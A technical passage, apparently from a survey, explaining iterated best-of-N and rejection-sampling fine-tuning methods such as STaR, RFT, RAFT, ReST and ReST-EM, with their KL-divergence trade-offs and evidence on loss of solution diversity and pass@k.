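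At the same KL divergence, best-of-N has a higher win rate than accepting the first sample whose score clears a threshold. Best-of-4 wins 80% of comparisons at 0.64 nats, while a threshold with the same divergence wins 74%. The threshold has the higher win rate when both methods use the same number of samples on average. A threshold that one sample in four clears takes four samples on average and wins 87.5% of comparisons, but its divergence is 1.39 nats. Best-of-N is therefore better for staying close to the sampling policy, and a threshold is better for getting high scores from a limited number of samples.

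The rules differ most on prompts that the model can't handle. Best-of-N always selects an answer, even when every answer in the batch is bad. In Chaudhry's counting experiment, a top-one rule would have added a wrong solution to the training set for each of the five unsolved problems. But keeping one answer per prompt gives every prompt equal weight, which avoids the tilt towards easy prompts. The recommendation system described earlier combines a top-one rule with a threshold.

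The selection rule also determines whether selection stops. With a fixed threshold or a pass/fail check, all the selection happens in the first exact round, so the total KL divergence stays at ln(1/w) unless the developers raise the standard, as in ReST. Best-of-N compares the latest model's outputs with each other, so it can keep selecting without such an adjustment and has no natural stopping point.

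### Training a model to match best-of-N

With unlimited data, fine-tuning on the winners would reproduce the best-of-N distribution exactly, but in practice it can fall well short. Gui and colleagues saw only a marginal improvement when they fine-tuned a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on the winners of batches of eight. *Variational Best-of-N Alignment* (Amini, Vieira and colleagues, 2024) also reports that this kind of fine-tuning gave a poor trade-off between reward and KL divergence.

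Fine-tuning on winners minimises KL(p_N ‖ π), where π is the model under training. This loss is large if π gives too little probability to answers that often win, but its weakness is that it barely penalises probability left on answers that never do. Suppose π still writes a bad answer 5% of the time, while best-of-N would do so once in a million. The divergence is then only 0.05 nats. The backward divergence, KL(π ‖ p_N), averages over the model's own answers and is 0.49 nats.

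Variational best-of-N, the method of Amini and colleagues, minimises the backward divergence with PPO. They show that this closely resembles maximising

(N − 1) × E_π[ln F(y)] − KL(π ‖ p).

Best-of-N is much like reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, in which the reward is the logarithm of an answer's quantile and a larger N weakens the penalty. An answer at the first percentile gets a reward of −4.6, a median answer −0.7 and the best answer 0, so the model gains far more from avoiding bad answers than from improving good ones. Sessa and colleagues suspect that this makes the reward model harder to exploit, but that remains a conjecture. Ranking gives no protection when the reward model ranks a bad answer highest.

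Amini and colleagues used several methods and settings to train GPT-2, a small model, to write favourable film reviews. Variational best-of-N produced half of the best available combinations of quality and KL divergence in each of their two comparisons. Sampling several answers and keeping the best still did better than any of the trained models.

BOND, the method of Sessa and colleagues, minimises a weighted average of the forward and backward divergences. Its practical version, J-BOND, trains the model to match best-of-2 sampling from a slowly moving average of its own past weights. For each prompt, J-BOND draws two answers from this averaged model and one from the current model. It fine-tunes on the better of the first two, and penalises the current model's answer by ln 16 if it scores below both. This value makes the average penalty for a median answer ln 2, which matches the log quantile.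 On a 7-billion-parameter Gemma model, J-BOND reached a higher reward at a given KL divergence than REINFORCE did with any of four penalty strengths. Sessa and colleagues consider it an advantage that developers don't have to choose a penalty strength in advance, but the KL divergence grew steadily throughout training, so developers must decide when to stop.

BoNBoN, from Gui and colleagues, also learns from the worst answer in each batch. In the exact best-of-N distribution, the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities of the best and the worst answer rises on average by

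(N − 1) × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(N − 1)),

which is 18.1 for N = 8. BoNBoN trains the model towards this value and also fine-tunes it on the best answer. The second part is necessary because a model can widen the ratio by making both answers less likely, and in the experiments this tended to favour very long replies. At win rates similar to BoNBoN's, rival methods that trained on preference pairs nearly doubled the average length of a reply.

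The evidence doesn't show which of these methods is best. BoNBoN did far better than its rivals in Gui and colleagues' tests, but supplied only 4% and 7% of the best combinations in Amini and colleagues' tests. Gui and colleagues also used a reward model as the ground truth, so their experiments show how well a model can imitate best-of-N when the ranking is right, but not what happens when it is wrong.

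### Training for the best of k answers

The methods above are meant to make a single answer as good as the best of several. Max@k training is meant for cases where users will still draw k answers and keep the best. It maximises the expected highest score among k samples, which is pass@k when scores are pass/fail.

Bagirov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025), in *The Best of N Worlds*, apply it to programming, with the share of tests passed as the score. The trainer samples n programs, considers every possible group of k, and credits each program with the top score of every group it belongs to. Suppose four programs score 0, 0.2, 0.5 and 1, and k is 2. Dividing each program's total by the number of groups, six, gives credits of 0.28, 0.28, 0.33 and 0.50. The two weakest programs receive the same credit because they share one pair, and in every other pair the stronger program sets the top score.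 Once the mean credit, 0.35, is subtracted, only the best program has a positive weight.

Bagirov and colleagues motivate this with a test of ordinary GRPO on a 7-billion-parameter coding model. The chance of solving a contest problem in one attempt rose from 21.1% to 25.7%, but the chance of solving it in 128 attempts fell from 54.1% to 51.6%. Their method improved max@k by up to 3.7 percentage points over the alternatives. They also adapt it to samples from a slightly older policy, using an approximation that is valid only if each answer's probability has changed little. A full round of fine-tuning on one large batch would often change those probabilities too much.

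### When best-of-N is the best rule

Gui and colleagues calculate the highest win rate that any policy can reach at a given KL divergence from the base model. The optimal policy multiplies each answer's probability by e^(cF), where the constant c sets the divergence. Best-of-N's win rate is within one percentage point of this maximum, with the widest gap at N = 2. Yang, Salamatian and colleagues (2024), in *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment*, find that for long answers best-of-N also approaches the optimum of reinforcement learning with a limit on the KL divergence. They treat tokens as independent of one another. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) studies the more realistic case of a Markov chain, in which each token depends on earlier ones.

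These results treat the metric as the true objective. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, instead assume a reward model with average error ε on the base model's answers, and judge selection by expected true reward. In their worst case, best-of-N falls short of a good comparison policy by at least 0.17 × ε × √N, so quadrupling N doubles this minimum loss. The proof relies on an answer with a probability of about 3/N, which is too rare to add much to the average error but has a 95% chance of appearing among N samples.

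Sriraman and Block reach a more favourable result with different measures. They judge a method by its win rate, and a reward model by how often it misorders two answers from the base model. By these measures, best-of-N with a well-chosen N comes within a logarithmic factor of the best guarantee available to any method that only samples answers and scores them. The two results are compatible because one very bad answer can greatly lower an average but counts as a single loss in a win rate. The measures coincide when scores are pass/fail, and in that case Huang and colleagues also find best-of-N optimal with a well-chosen N. The win rate suits chatbot replies that people compare in pairs, but expected reward is safer where a rare failure could do serious harm.

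Neither result supports a very large N. Best-of-N can make an answer at most N times more likely, so the proof by Sriraman and Block limits the rate of misordered pairs to N times its original value. A reward model that misorders 1% of pairs from the base model could misorder up to 16% after best-of-16. After a second exact round the limit is 256%, which is above 100% and so no longer constrains the error rate. Picking at random from the top N/M samples keeps the limit at M times the original rate, however large N is, but only within one round. Repeating this rule compounds the selection just as fast, since two rounds with M = 16 select the top 1/256.

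## The main algorithms and their results

STaR, from 2022, was the earliest of five well-known versions of the loop. *Scaling Relationship on Learning Mathematical Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Yuan, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) introduced rejection-sampling fine-tuning (RFT), and *RAFT* (Dong, Xiong and colleagues, 2023) introduced reward-ranked fine-tuning. ReST appeared later that year, followed by ReST-EM, a simplified version from Singh and colleagues. The five differ in how many answers the model samples, which answers the developers keep, what they train on, and which model they fine-tune in each round.

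| Method | Samples per prompt | Answers kept | Training data | Model fine-tuned each round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STaR | 1, plus 1 with a hint if it fails | correct ones | kept answers | original |
| RFT | usually 100 | correct ones with different equations | kept answers and human solutions | original (one round only) |
| RAFT | 8 to 32 | the highest-scoring one | kept answers | latest |
| ReST | 25 to 1,000 | all above a rising threshold | kept answers and human translations above the threshold | latest |
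| ReST-EM | 32 or 64 | up to 10 correct ones | kept answers | original |

### STaR and its hints

Zelikman and colleagues trained GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters. They showed it a few worked examples and then a new question. The model wrote one solution by greedy decoding, always choosing the most probable next token. If the final answer was right, the solution went into the training set. If it was wrong, the researchers added the correct answer to the prompt as a hint and let the model try again. They kept the second attempt if its final answer was right, but removed the hint from the prompt before training so that the model would learn to write the reasoning without it. They then fine-tuned a fresh copy of GPT-J on the kept solutions and used it to start the next round.

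Hints let the model learn from problems it can't yet solve. In a test on addition with written-out working, GPT-J at first got fewer than 1% of two-digit sums right. One round with hints raised this to 32%, and the model went on to learn sums of several lengths at once. Without hints, it made little progress on longer sums until it had mastered shorter ones. After 16 rounds, STaR reached 89.5% on sums of one to five digits, compared with 76.3% for a model trained on 10,000 sums without any working.

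The benefit was smaller on other tasks. On common-sense questions, STaR scored 68.8% without hints and 72.5% with them, while GPT-J scored 60.0% after training to give the answer directly. On the word problems of GSM8K, STaR scored 10.1% without hints and 10.7% with them, but the version with hints took ten more rounds. GPT-J trained to give the answer directly scored 5.8%.

Zelikman and colleagues found that trying to solve hard problems by sampling more answers at a higher temperature, which makes the choice of tokens more random, gave worse models. At temperatures of 0.5 and 0.7, more of the correct answers came from faulty reasoning. The four later methods all sampled at 0.7 or higher and still improved their models. One likely reason is that their models were stronger, so a right answer was better evidence of sound reasoning.

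### RFT and the value of different solutions

Yuan and colleagues first fine-tuned LLaMA models on the human-written solutions in GSM8K. Each fine-tuned model then wrote 100 solutions to every training problem. A program discarded those with a wrong final answer or a wrong calculation, and kept one solution for each distinct list of equations. The researchers added the remaining solutions to the human ones and fine-tuned the original pretrained model on the combined set.

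| Model | Human solutions only | With RFT | Correct solutions per problem | Distinct solutions per problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 35.9% | 41.7% | 53.3 | 5.25 |
| LLaMA-13B | 43.0% | 49.1% | 62.5 | 5.26 |
| LLaMA-33B | 54.6% | 54.5% | 88.7 | 2.78 |

The 33-billion-parameter model wrote the most correct solutions but did not improve when trained on them. It had overfitted the training problems and mostly repeated the same few methods. Training on all the correct solutions, including duplicates, gave about the same accuracy as training on only the distinct ones, even though the 7-billion-parameter model had roughly ten times as many solutions when duplicates were kept. Accuracy therefore seems to depend more on the number of distinct correct solutions than on the total number.

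Drawing more samples adds variety only slowly. Doubling the samples per problem from 50 to 100 raised the 7-billion-parameter model's distinct solutions per problem from 3.94 to 5.25. Pooling solutions from several models worked better, giving about 13 distinct solutions per problem and raising LLaMA-7B's accuracy to 49.3%. The largest model also improved when it trained on solutions from the smaller ones. But with pooling, a model no longer learns only from its own answers, so the gain is partly a transfer of knowledge between models.

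### RAFT and the reward model

RAFT applied the loop to open-ended conversation. Dong and colleagues used a dataset in which people had chosen the more helpful or less harmful of two chatbot replies. They fine-tuned LLaMA-7B on the chosen replies and trained a smaller reward model, which correctly predicted people's choices for 75% of held-out pairs. In each round, the language model wrote up to 32 replies to each of 2,048 prompts. The researchers kept the reply with the highest reward for each prompt and fine-tuned the latest model on these replies. With 32 replies per prompt, the rewards levelled off after 10 to 12 rounds.

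RAFT raised the average reward from 0.77 to 2.29, above the 1.87 that the reward model gave to the replies people had chosen. PPO reached 2.08 with a strong KL penalty and about 2.16 with a weaker one. Perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts the chosen replies, rose less with RAFT (from 3.78 to 4.03) than with PPO (to 4.16 or more).

People also compared the models' replies to 100 test prompts without knowing which model had written them.

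| RAFT with 32 samples against | RAFT preferred | Other preferred | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with a strong KL penalty | 66 | 14 | 20 |
| PPO with a weaker KL penalty | 44 | 32 | 24 |
| RAFT with 8 samples | 40 | 24 | 36 |

Only the lead over PPO with a strong penalty is clearly too large to be chance. Still, the raters tended to prefer replies produced with 32 samples to those produced with 8, so these ratings give no sign that the extra selection pressure made the replies worse.

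The comparison with PPO wasn't entirely fair. PPO keeps four models in memory at once: the policy, a reference copy, the reward model, and a critic that estimates future reward. To fit them, Dong and colleagues trained only a small set of added weights with PPO, whereas RAFT could load one model at a time and train all its weights. The results are therefore better evidence that RAFT is practical on limited hardware than that it is the better algorithm. RAFT took about 7 hours, and the fastest PPO run took 8.7.

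Dong and colleagues also tried subtracting a KL penalty from each reply's reward before ranking:

adjusted reward = r − β ln[π(y | x) / p₀(y | x)],

where π is the latest policy, p₀ is the initial one and β sets the strength of the penalty. With 8 samples per prompt, raising β from 0 to 0.1 kept the model closer to its starting point but lowered the average reward from 2.14 to 2.03. Perplexity hardly changed.

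### ReST and its human ratings

Gulcehre and colleagues split each round of ReST into a Grow step and several Improve steps. In the Grow step, the latest model writes many translations of each source sentence, and the reward model scores them. The researchers add these to the original human translations. In each Improve step, they fine-tune the model on every translation that scores above a threshold. The next Improve step starts from the resulting model and uses a higher threshold and a lower learning rate. On a reward scale from 0 to 1, the thresholds were 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 0.95 and 0.99, and runs with fewer Improve steps skipped the lowest thresholds.

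Sampling takes a lot of compute, and this schedule can reuse each batch for several Improve steps. Each increase in the threshold leaves fewer but better translations. Starting each step from the previous model helps to avoid overfitting as the set shrinks.

The main comparison used IWSLT 2014, a set of German sentences with English translations. The model wrote 100 translations per sentence, or 16 million in each Grow step. The scores below are average rewards on a scale from 0 to 100.

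| Training | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Supervised training on human translations | 70.9 |
| One Grow step, no Improve steps | 71.9 |
| One Grow step, four Improve steps | 77.8 |
| Two Grow steps, three Improve steps | 83.1 |
| Online PPO | 71.6 |

Training on the model's own unfiltered translations added only one point, so most of the gain from the first batch came from selection. A second Grow step raised the best reward by 5.3 points on this task, but by only 0.8 on a larger English-to-Chinese dataset.

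PPO sampled 24 million translations, more than the ReST run that scored 77.8 but fewer than the one that scored 83.1, which used 32 million. PPO's BLEU score fell by nearly 8 points, while ReST's stayed the same. Gulcehre and colleagues say this may mean that PPO was exploiting the reward model. However, PPO gained only 0.7 points of reward over supervised training, so the setup may just have suited it badly.

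Human raters then scored translations from 0 to 6. They rated every ReST variant above the supervised model, but their ranking of the variants differed from the ranking by reward score. They favoured stopping after one Grow step. They also gave high marks to a variant trained with a more complex loss and a KL penalty, although plain fine-tuning on the selected translations earned the highest rewards.

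Gulcehre and colleagues examined the reward model to find out why. When human raters gave a translation 3 or less, the reward model's scores varied widely, probably because it had trained mostly on good translations. Sometimes repeating a sentence raised its reward. The human ratings confirm that ReST improved on supervised training, but they also show that the researchers couldn't reliably use the reward model to choose a version or decide when to stop.

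ReST can also reduce the computation needed to use a model. The best variant needed fewer than 10 samples per sentence to match the reward that the supervised model reached with the best of 200, because much of the selection had already happened during training.

### ReST-EM on mathematics and programming

Singh and colleagues tested ReST-EM on Google's PaLM 2 models, using tasks that a program could mark right or wrong. They trained the models on 7,500 competition mathematics problems from MATH and 2,342 introductory programming problems from APPS. In each round, the model wrote 32 solutions to each MATH problem and 64 to each APPS problem.

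They kept at most 10 correct solutions per problem, which reduces the weight of easy problems. In the earlier example with solve rates of 0.9 and 0.1, the cap cuts the easy problem's solutions from 29 to 10, so the easy problem gets about three times the weight of the hard one instead of nine times.

ReST-EM uses no human-written solutions, yet it beat fine-tuning on them, partly because the model could supply several solutions to a problem where people had written one. To control for this, Singh and colleagues took about 5,000 MATH problems that the model had solved and trained one model on a human solution to each and another on a single model-written solution. The model-written solutions still gave better results. Singh and colleagues suggest that these solutions are easier to learn from because they are closer to what the model would write.

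Larger models gained slightly more. Accuracy on MATH rose by 5.94 percentage points for the small PaLM 2-S and 6.34 for the large PaLM 2-L. With RFT, by contrast, the largest LLaMA model gained nothing. This may be because MATH is harder than GSM8K. Nearly 90% of LLaMA-33B's attempts at the GSM8K training problems were already correct, so it had little left to learn from them.

### Repeated rounds and overfitting

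On MATH, the large model reached 41.0% in the second round and 41.9% in the third. Singh and colleagues also tried a single round with three times as many samples from the base model, which gave 40.3%. Repeating the loop thus did better than drawing one large batch, but only by 1.6 points. The size of the benefit is uncertain because fine-tuning results varied somewhat. In a separate one-round test, training on 4,000 problems gave slightly lower accuracy than training on 2,000. Repeating the experiments to measure such variation would have cost too much.

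On APPS, most of the improvement came in the first round. In the second round, test accuracy fell while accuracy on the training problems kept rising. Accuracy also fell on HumanEval, a separate set of programming problems used only for testing. The researchers suspect overfitting, since APPS has less than a third as many training problems as MATH. The tests that check each program were as reliable in the second round as in the first, but higher scores on the training problems no longer meant that the model was getting better at programming. Developers can detect this by checking accuracy on problems kept out of training.

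Singh and colleagues restarted fine-tuning from the base model in every round, partly to limit such overfitting, whereas ReST continues from the latest model. They compared the two approaches using a version of PaLM 2 built for programming. Both did about equally well on APPS, but restarting gave much better results on HumanEval. This supports the idea that restarting removes changes that the selected answers don't require, though the evidence comes from one model and two benchmarks.

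The fine-tuned PaLM 2-L had a higher pass@k than the base model at every k that Singh and colleagues tried, and the gap was usually widest at k = 1. The most common answer among 64 samples was correct on 44.0% of MATH problems for the base model and 48.8% for the fine-tuned model. Training improved single answers in these experiments without worsening results over many attempts, although later work has found such a tradeoff in other settings.

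### Training on the best and worst answers

All five methods discard the unsuccessful answers, whereas direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues proposed in 2023, learns from pairs of a better and a worse answer. Developers can use DPO in the loop by sampling several answers to a prompt and pairing the best with the worst. *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* (Xiong, Yao and colleagues, 2025) cites several projects that ignore the answers in between, because small differences in score are less reliable.

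Let a⁺ be the better answer to a prompt x and a⁻ the worse one. The DPO loss is

−ln σ(β ln[π(a⁺ | x) / π_ref(a⁺ | x)] − β ln[π(a⁻ | x) / π_ref(a⁻ | x)]),

where π is the model under training and π_ref is a frozen reference model, usually the initial one. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls when a⁺ becomes more likely relative to a⁻ than it was under the reference model.

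The two models are identical at the start, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is ln 2, or 0.69. If training then doubles the probability of a⁺ and halves that of a⁻, the difference between the logarithms becomes ln 4. The loss falls to 0.22 with β = 1, but only to 0.63 with β = 0.1. A small β therefore leaves strong pressure to keep moving away from the reference model, and this pressure fades sooner as β increases.

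The loss depends only on the relative probability of the two answers, so it can fall even when the good answer, a⁺, becomes less likely. This would happen, for example, if the probability of a⁺ halved and that of a⁻ dropped to an eighth. BoNBoN avoids this problem by also fine-tuning on the best answer.

DPO was originally a method for fixed datasets. In iterative DPO, the latest model writes new answers, the metric ranks them, and the developers train on pairs of better and worse answers. With a pass/fail metric, a prompt provides a pair only if the model gives at least one right answer and one wrong one. Prompts that the model always solves therefore can't dominate the training set, as they can in a loop that imitates every correct answer.

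### How much online training adds

Xiong and colleagues compared several of these methods with online reinforcement learning on a collection of about 860,000 maths problems. In each iteration, the model wrote four answers to each of 1,024 problems. RAFT then trained the model on only the correct answers. A modified version, RAFT++, also used importance weights and clipping, as PPO and GRPO do. The table gives average accuracy on three sets of maths problems.

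| Method | Qwen2.5-Math-7B-base | LLaMA-3.2-3B-instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 23.6% | 13.1% |
| Iterative DPO | 48.8% | not reported |
| RAFT | 52.3% | 25.9% |
| PPO | 52.5% | 26.9% |
| REINFORCE | 53.9% | 24.2% |
| RAFT++ | 56.1% | 27.6% |
| GRPO | 56.3% | 28.4% |

RAFT++ scored within a percentage point of GRPO on both models, though it learned only from correct answers. Clipping was essential to this result, since adding importance weights without it did worse than plain RAFT. Methods that also learn from wrong answers did not always beat RAFT. Iterative DPO scored lower, as did REINFORCE on the smaller model.

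GRPO subtracts the average score of a group of answers from each score and divides by the standard deviation. If one answer in four is right, the right answer gets a weight of 1.73 and each wrong answer gets −0.58. If all four are wrong, their scores are equal and the prompt contributes nothing. REINFORCE, with scores of 1 and −1, makes all four less likely, with no correct answer to make more likely. When Xiong and colleagues removed prompts with only wrong answers from REINFORCE training, performance improved sharply, while dividing by the standard deviation added little. After they also removed prompts with only correct answers, REINFORCE matched GRPO, scoring 56.4% and 28.5% on the two models. They conclude that GRPO's advantage over REINFORCE comes mainly from which prompts it leaves out.

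Wrong answers did help later in training. RAFT++ learned faster than GRPO for roughly the first 100 iterations, then slowed down and fell behind. Its entropy, which measures how widely a policy spreads its probability over different tokens, had dropped much faster than GRPO's. Xiong and colleagues think the model had stopped exploring enough different solutions. Changing the clipping limits so that unlikely tokens could gain probability more easily kept the entropy higher and improved the later results.

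Both versions of RAFT here drew new samples after only a few updates, so they were close to online training. The results show that imitating correct answers can nearly match GRPO, but they don't establish that this holds with a few large batches. Chaudhry tested the loop with large batches on counting problems, where three rounds finished 7.7 percentage points behind GRPO. The main comparison used three sets of prompts, with three training runs for each combination of prompt set and method. One set was limited to problems that the base model sometimes solved. GRPO ignores prompts whose samples all get the same result, and without this set, the effect of that filtering could be mistaken for a better way of learning.

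Lanchantin and colleagues' experiment with pairs also found that old samples hurt performance, with a single fixed batch finishing about five points behind frequent refreshing. Together, the three studies suggest that relying on old samples hurts the loop more than discarding wrong answers does. This conclusion is tentative because the studies used different models and tasks, and none varied both factors in a single experiment.

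*Reference-Sampled Boltzmann Projection for KL-Regularized RLVR* (2026) shows that training on a fixed batch has the same target as online reinforcement learning with a KL penalty if the answers are sampled from the reference model and each is weighted by e^(r/β), where r is the answer's score and β is the strength of the penalty. With a pass/fail score and β = 0.5, a right answer gets e² (about 7.4) times the weight of a wrong one. On the earlier counting problem, this would raise the share of right solutions from 0.375 to 0.82. Plain filtering gives wrong answers no weight, which corresponds to a penalty close to zero. Even with the right weights, a limited batch may not contain the answers that online training would find.

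### Where developers use the loop now

For tasks with an exact check, *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, recommends skipping iterated best-of-N training and going straight to reinforcement learning, starting from a model that already follows instructions. It suggests a short stage of supervised fine-tuning only if the model's attempts give reinforcement learning nothing to reward.

Published training pipelines often combine selection with online training. The *Kwai Keye-VL 1.5 Technical Report* (2025) describes a model for images, video and text. After supervised fine-tuning and a first stage of reinforcement learning, the developers sampled answers from the improved model, selected the best with a reward model and used them for further fine-tuning. This raised the average on a group of general tests from 75.3 to 76.3. They then selected data again for another stage of reinforcement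 learning. In a test on an earlier version of the model, adding a round of selection and a second stage of reinforcement learning raised the average maths score from 60.4 to 62.2. The comparison model had only one stage of reinforcement learning, so some of this gain may have come from the extra training rather than the selection.

Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0 also has a selection stage between two stages of reinforcement learning. In both pipelines, online training finds better solutions, and fine-tuning then teaches them to a model more stably. In the original loop, by contrast, fine-tuning on selected answers had to provide all the improvement.

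The loop can still be the main method where online training is impractical. *Openpi Comet* (2025) describes an entry to a simulated robotics competition. Its developers ruled out online reinforcement learning because it needed too many attempts and two kinds of graphics processor, one for the simulation and one for training. Instead, they changed the robot's starting position slightly, let the current policy attempt each task, and kept the successful attempts as new demonstrations. Over three rounds they collected an average of 8,500 attempts per round, but trained on only 1,469 after removing duplicates and balancing the tasks.

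Developers may also run the loop unintentionally. *Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs* (2025) studies training each generation of a model on valid solutions from earlier generations. It proves that this is a special case of REINFORCE with a pass/fail reward, although nobody has written down the reward. If users mostly save or publish the answers they like, and those answers enter the next model's training data, the users' choices act as the metric.

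## Loss of variety and the limits of self-generated data

Even with a perfect metric, the loop can train only on answers the model writes. With 32 samples per round, a problem with a solve rate of 0.01 yields at least one correct solution in only 27.5% of rounds.

Selection can also leave correct methods out of the training data. Suppose 20% of a model's correct solutions to a geometry problem use coordinates and the other 80% use similar triangles. If the developers keep one correct solution, the chance that it doesn't use coordinates is 80%. If they keep ten, the chance that none uses coordinates is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. Fine-tuning on a set without the coordinate method makes the model less likely to use that method, even though it works just as well.

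### How rounds narrow the data

An exact round preserves the ratio between any two passing answers, but a small sample changes it at random, and the next round starts from the changed ratio. Biologists call the same process genetic drift. Suppose the developers keep K correct solutions per problem, and the fine-tuned model then uses the methods in the same proportions as those solutions. The chance that two of its correct solutions use different methods is multiplied, on average, by 1 − 1/K each round. For the geometry problem, this chance starts at 2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32, and with K = 10 it averages 0.19 after five rounds. A method that disappears can't return, so after enough rounds only one remains, and there is a 20% chance that it's the coordinate method.

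Real models probably lose methods more slowly. They use the same weights for every problem, so a method that disappears from the solutions to one problem may survive because it still appears in the solutions to another.

The bias towards easy problems, described earlier, is far stronger when the model rarely solves the hard ones. With 32 samples per problem and equal numbers of problems at solve rates of 0.9 and 0.01, the hard problems supply 1% of the correct solutions, or 3% if the developers keep at most ten per problem. More rounds give each hard problem more chances. Over five rounds, the chance of solving it at least once is 80% if its solve rate stays the same, but only 62% if training on the easy problems halves that rate after the first round.

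### Diversity and pass@k over rounds

In *Progress or Regress?*, Wu, Li and Liu (2024) ran the loop on three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, using common-sense questions, two sets of maths problems and programming tasks. In each round they sampled 50 answers per problem and trained the latest model on the correct ones. LLaMA-2-7B's accuracy on GSM8K rose from 41.6% to 53.9% over five rounds, but gains generally levelled off after four or five.

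The answers of one of the models, Mistral-7B, became less varied from round to round on three measures: the number of distinct word sequences, the difference in meaning between answers as computed by a separate network, and, in maths, the number of distinct equations. All three fell for both correct and incorrect answers. Iterative DPO also reduced variety.

Wu and colleagues then looked at the test problems that a later model solved and the first-round model had missed. When they let the first-round model try these problems up to 64 times, it solved nearly all of them. They concluded that the later rounds mostly taught the model to pick correct answers it could already produce. However, they counted a problem as missed after a single failed attempt, so the set was bound to include some that the first-round model often solved. On multiple-choice questions, 64 guesses would also nearly always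 include the right option.

Their evidence on difficulty is more worrying. They trained models on GSM8K and tested them on harder algebra problems, sorted into five levels. Repeated fine-tuning on correct answers lowered overall accuracy. Iterative DPO raised it, but the relative accuracy gap between the easiest and hardest levels widened with every method.

In *B-STaR*, Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2024) also tracked coverage, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in many attempts. They trained Mistral-7B on MATH, with 32 samples per problem in each round. Of their versions of the loop, Online RFT drew new samples most often, every 500 training steps for nine rounds.

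| Training on MATH | Pass@1 | Pass@32 | At least four distinct correct solutions in 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human solutions only | 17.0% | 60.8% | 31.2% |
| ReST-EM | 22.8% | 60.0% | 33.6% |
| Iterative RFT | 24.2% | 63.4% | 38.2% |
| Online RFT | 23.0% | 57.2% | 38.2% |
| Online RFT with a process reward model | 23.2% | 62.6% | 39.2% |
| B-STaR | 27.8% | 67.2% | 42.2% |

After online RFT, the model was more likely to find several solutions to a problem but solved fewer problems overall. One would expect this if training strengthened solutions that the model found fairly often and lost some of the rare ones. But iterative RFT improved coverage on MATH, and online RFT improved it on programming problems, from 43.5% to 45.8%. Singh and colleagues also found gains at every k in their ReST-EM experiments.

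A process reward model, which scores each step of a solution, helped to preserve variety. Zeng and colleagues suspect that filtering by the final answer alone leaves mostly similar reasoning. Their own method, B-STaR, also adjusts the sampling temperature and the reward threshold each round to maximise a "balance score":

balance score = min(c/c\*, 1) × c/n,

where n is the number of answers kept for a problem, c is the number of distinct correct ones among them, and c\* is the number the developers want. If they want four and keep five answers, of which three are distinct and correct, the score is 0.75 × 0.6 = 0.45. The best temperature rose from 0.5 in the first round to about 1.1 later, so the model needed more randomness as its answers became more alike.

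*Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) provides the main evidence that loss of coverage is not inevitable. The researchers ran the loop on GSM8K with Qwen-1.5-7B. For large k, pass@k fell over the rounds when the model judged its own answers and when a 72-billion-parameter model judged them, but not when the researchers selected answers using the correct labels. They attribute the loss to wrong answers that an imperfect judge accepts.

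This fits Zeng and colleagues' result on the same benchmark, where online RFT left pass@32 almost unchanged (88.1%, against 88.5% with human solutions only). Models solve most GSM8K problems often enough that a limited sample usually includes a correct solution. Training may therefore preserve coverage on easy problems with an exact check, but less reliably on hard ones. Pass@k also measures how many problems a model solves, not how many different methods it uses, so it can stay steady while the variety that Wu and colleagues measured declines.

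### Whether training adds solutions

If training only makes existing solutions more likely, a base model should match the trained one when given enough attempts. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this for online reinforcement learning with exact checks in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. Across maths, programming and visual reasoning, the trained models did better with few attempts per problem, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts grew. On one maths benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model scored about nine points higher than its trained version at 128 attempts per problem.

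A two-problem example shows how the curves can cross. Suppose a base model solves an easier problem with probability 0.2 and a harder one with probability 0.02, and training changes these to 0.8 and 0.001. Average pass@1 rises from 0.11 to 0.40, while average pass@256 falls from 0.997 to 0.61. In one training run, Yue and colleagues saw pass@1 on the training problems rise from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 steadily declined. On a separate benchmark, the number of problems the model never solved went up.

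They also found, in a test on only two problems, that the trained model's solutions were fairly probable under the base model, which suggests that the base model could have produced them. The trained model's less random output explained only part of its lost coverage, since raising its temperature to compensate didn't close the gap. Distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's solutions, did raise coverage above the base model's, which supports the view that new solutions have to come from outside the model.

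In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) reply that pass@k overstates the ability of base models, which often reach the right answer through faulty reasoning. They count a solution only if both its reasoning and its answer are right. By this measure, a trained 32-billion-parameter model scored higher than its base model at every k up to 1,024 on two recent sets of competition problems. The advantage was less clear on two easier benchmarks and absent on a benchmark with many physics questions.

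Wen and colleagues relied on an 8-billion-parameter model to grade the reasoning, though they had it grade each solution several times and checked some of the hardest cases by hand. They also proved that training favours sound reasoning on average, provided sound reasoning reaches the right answer more often than faulty reasoning. The average can improve even while the model loses the ability to solve some problems, so the proof doesn't settle the question of coverage.

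Yue and colleagues had also checked for lucky guesses. Of the 25 hardest GSM8K problems that the base model solved, 24 had at least one solution with correct reasoning. On harder competition problems, the same was true of five out of six, a sample too small to rule out Wen and colleagues' explanation. Programming problems provide better evidence, because a guess will rarely pass a full set of tests. The base models again overtook the trained ones on these problems, but Wen and colleagues cite another project whose trained model kept its lead on a programming benchmark.

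Two papers from 2026 continue the dispute. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* places the loss of coverage in "boundary" problems, which the base model solves only occasionally. Training can wipe out these rare successes, whereas the model has little coverage to lose on problems far beyond its ability. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* claims that a curriculum, a planned sequence of training problems, can take a model beyond the abilities of its base model.

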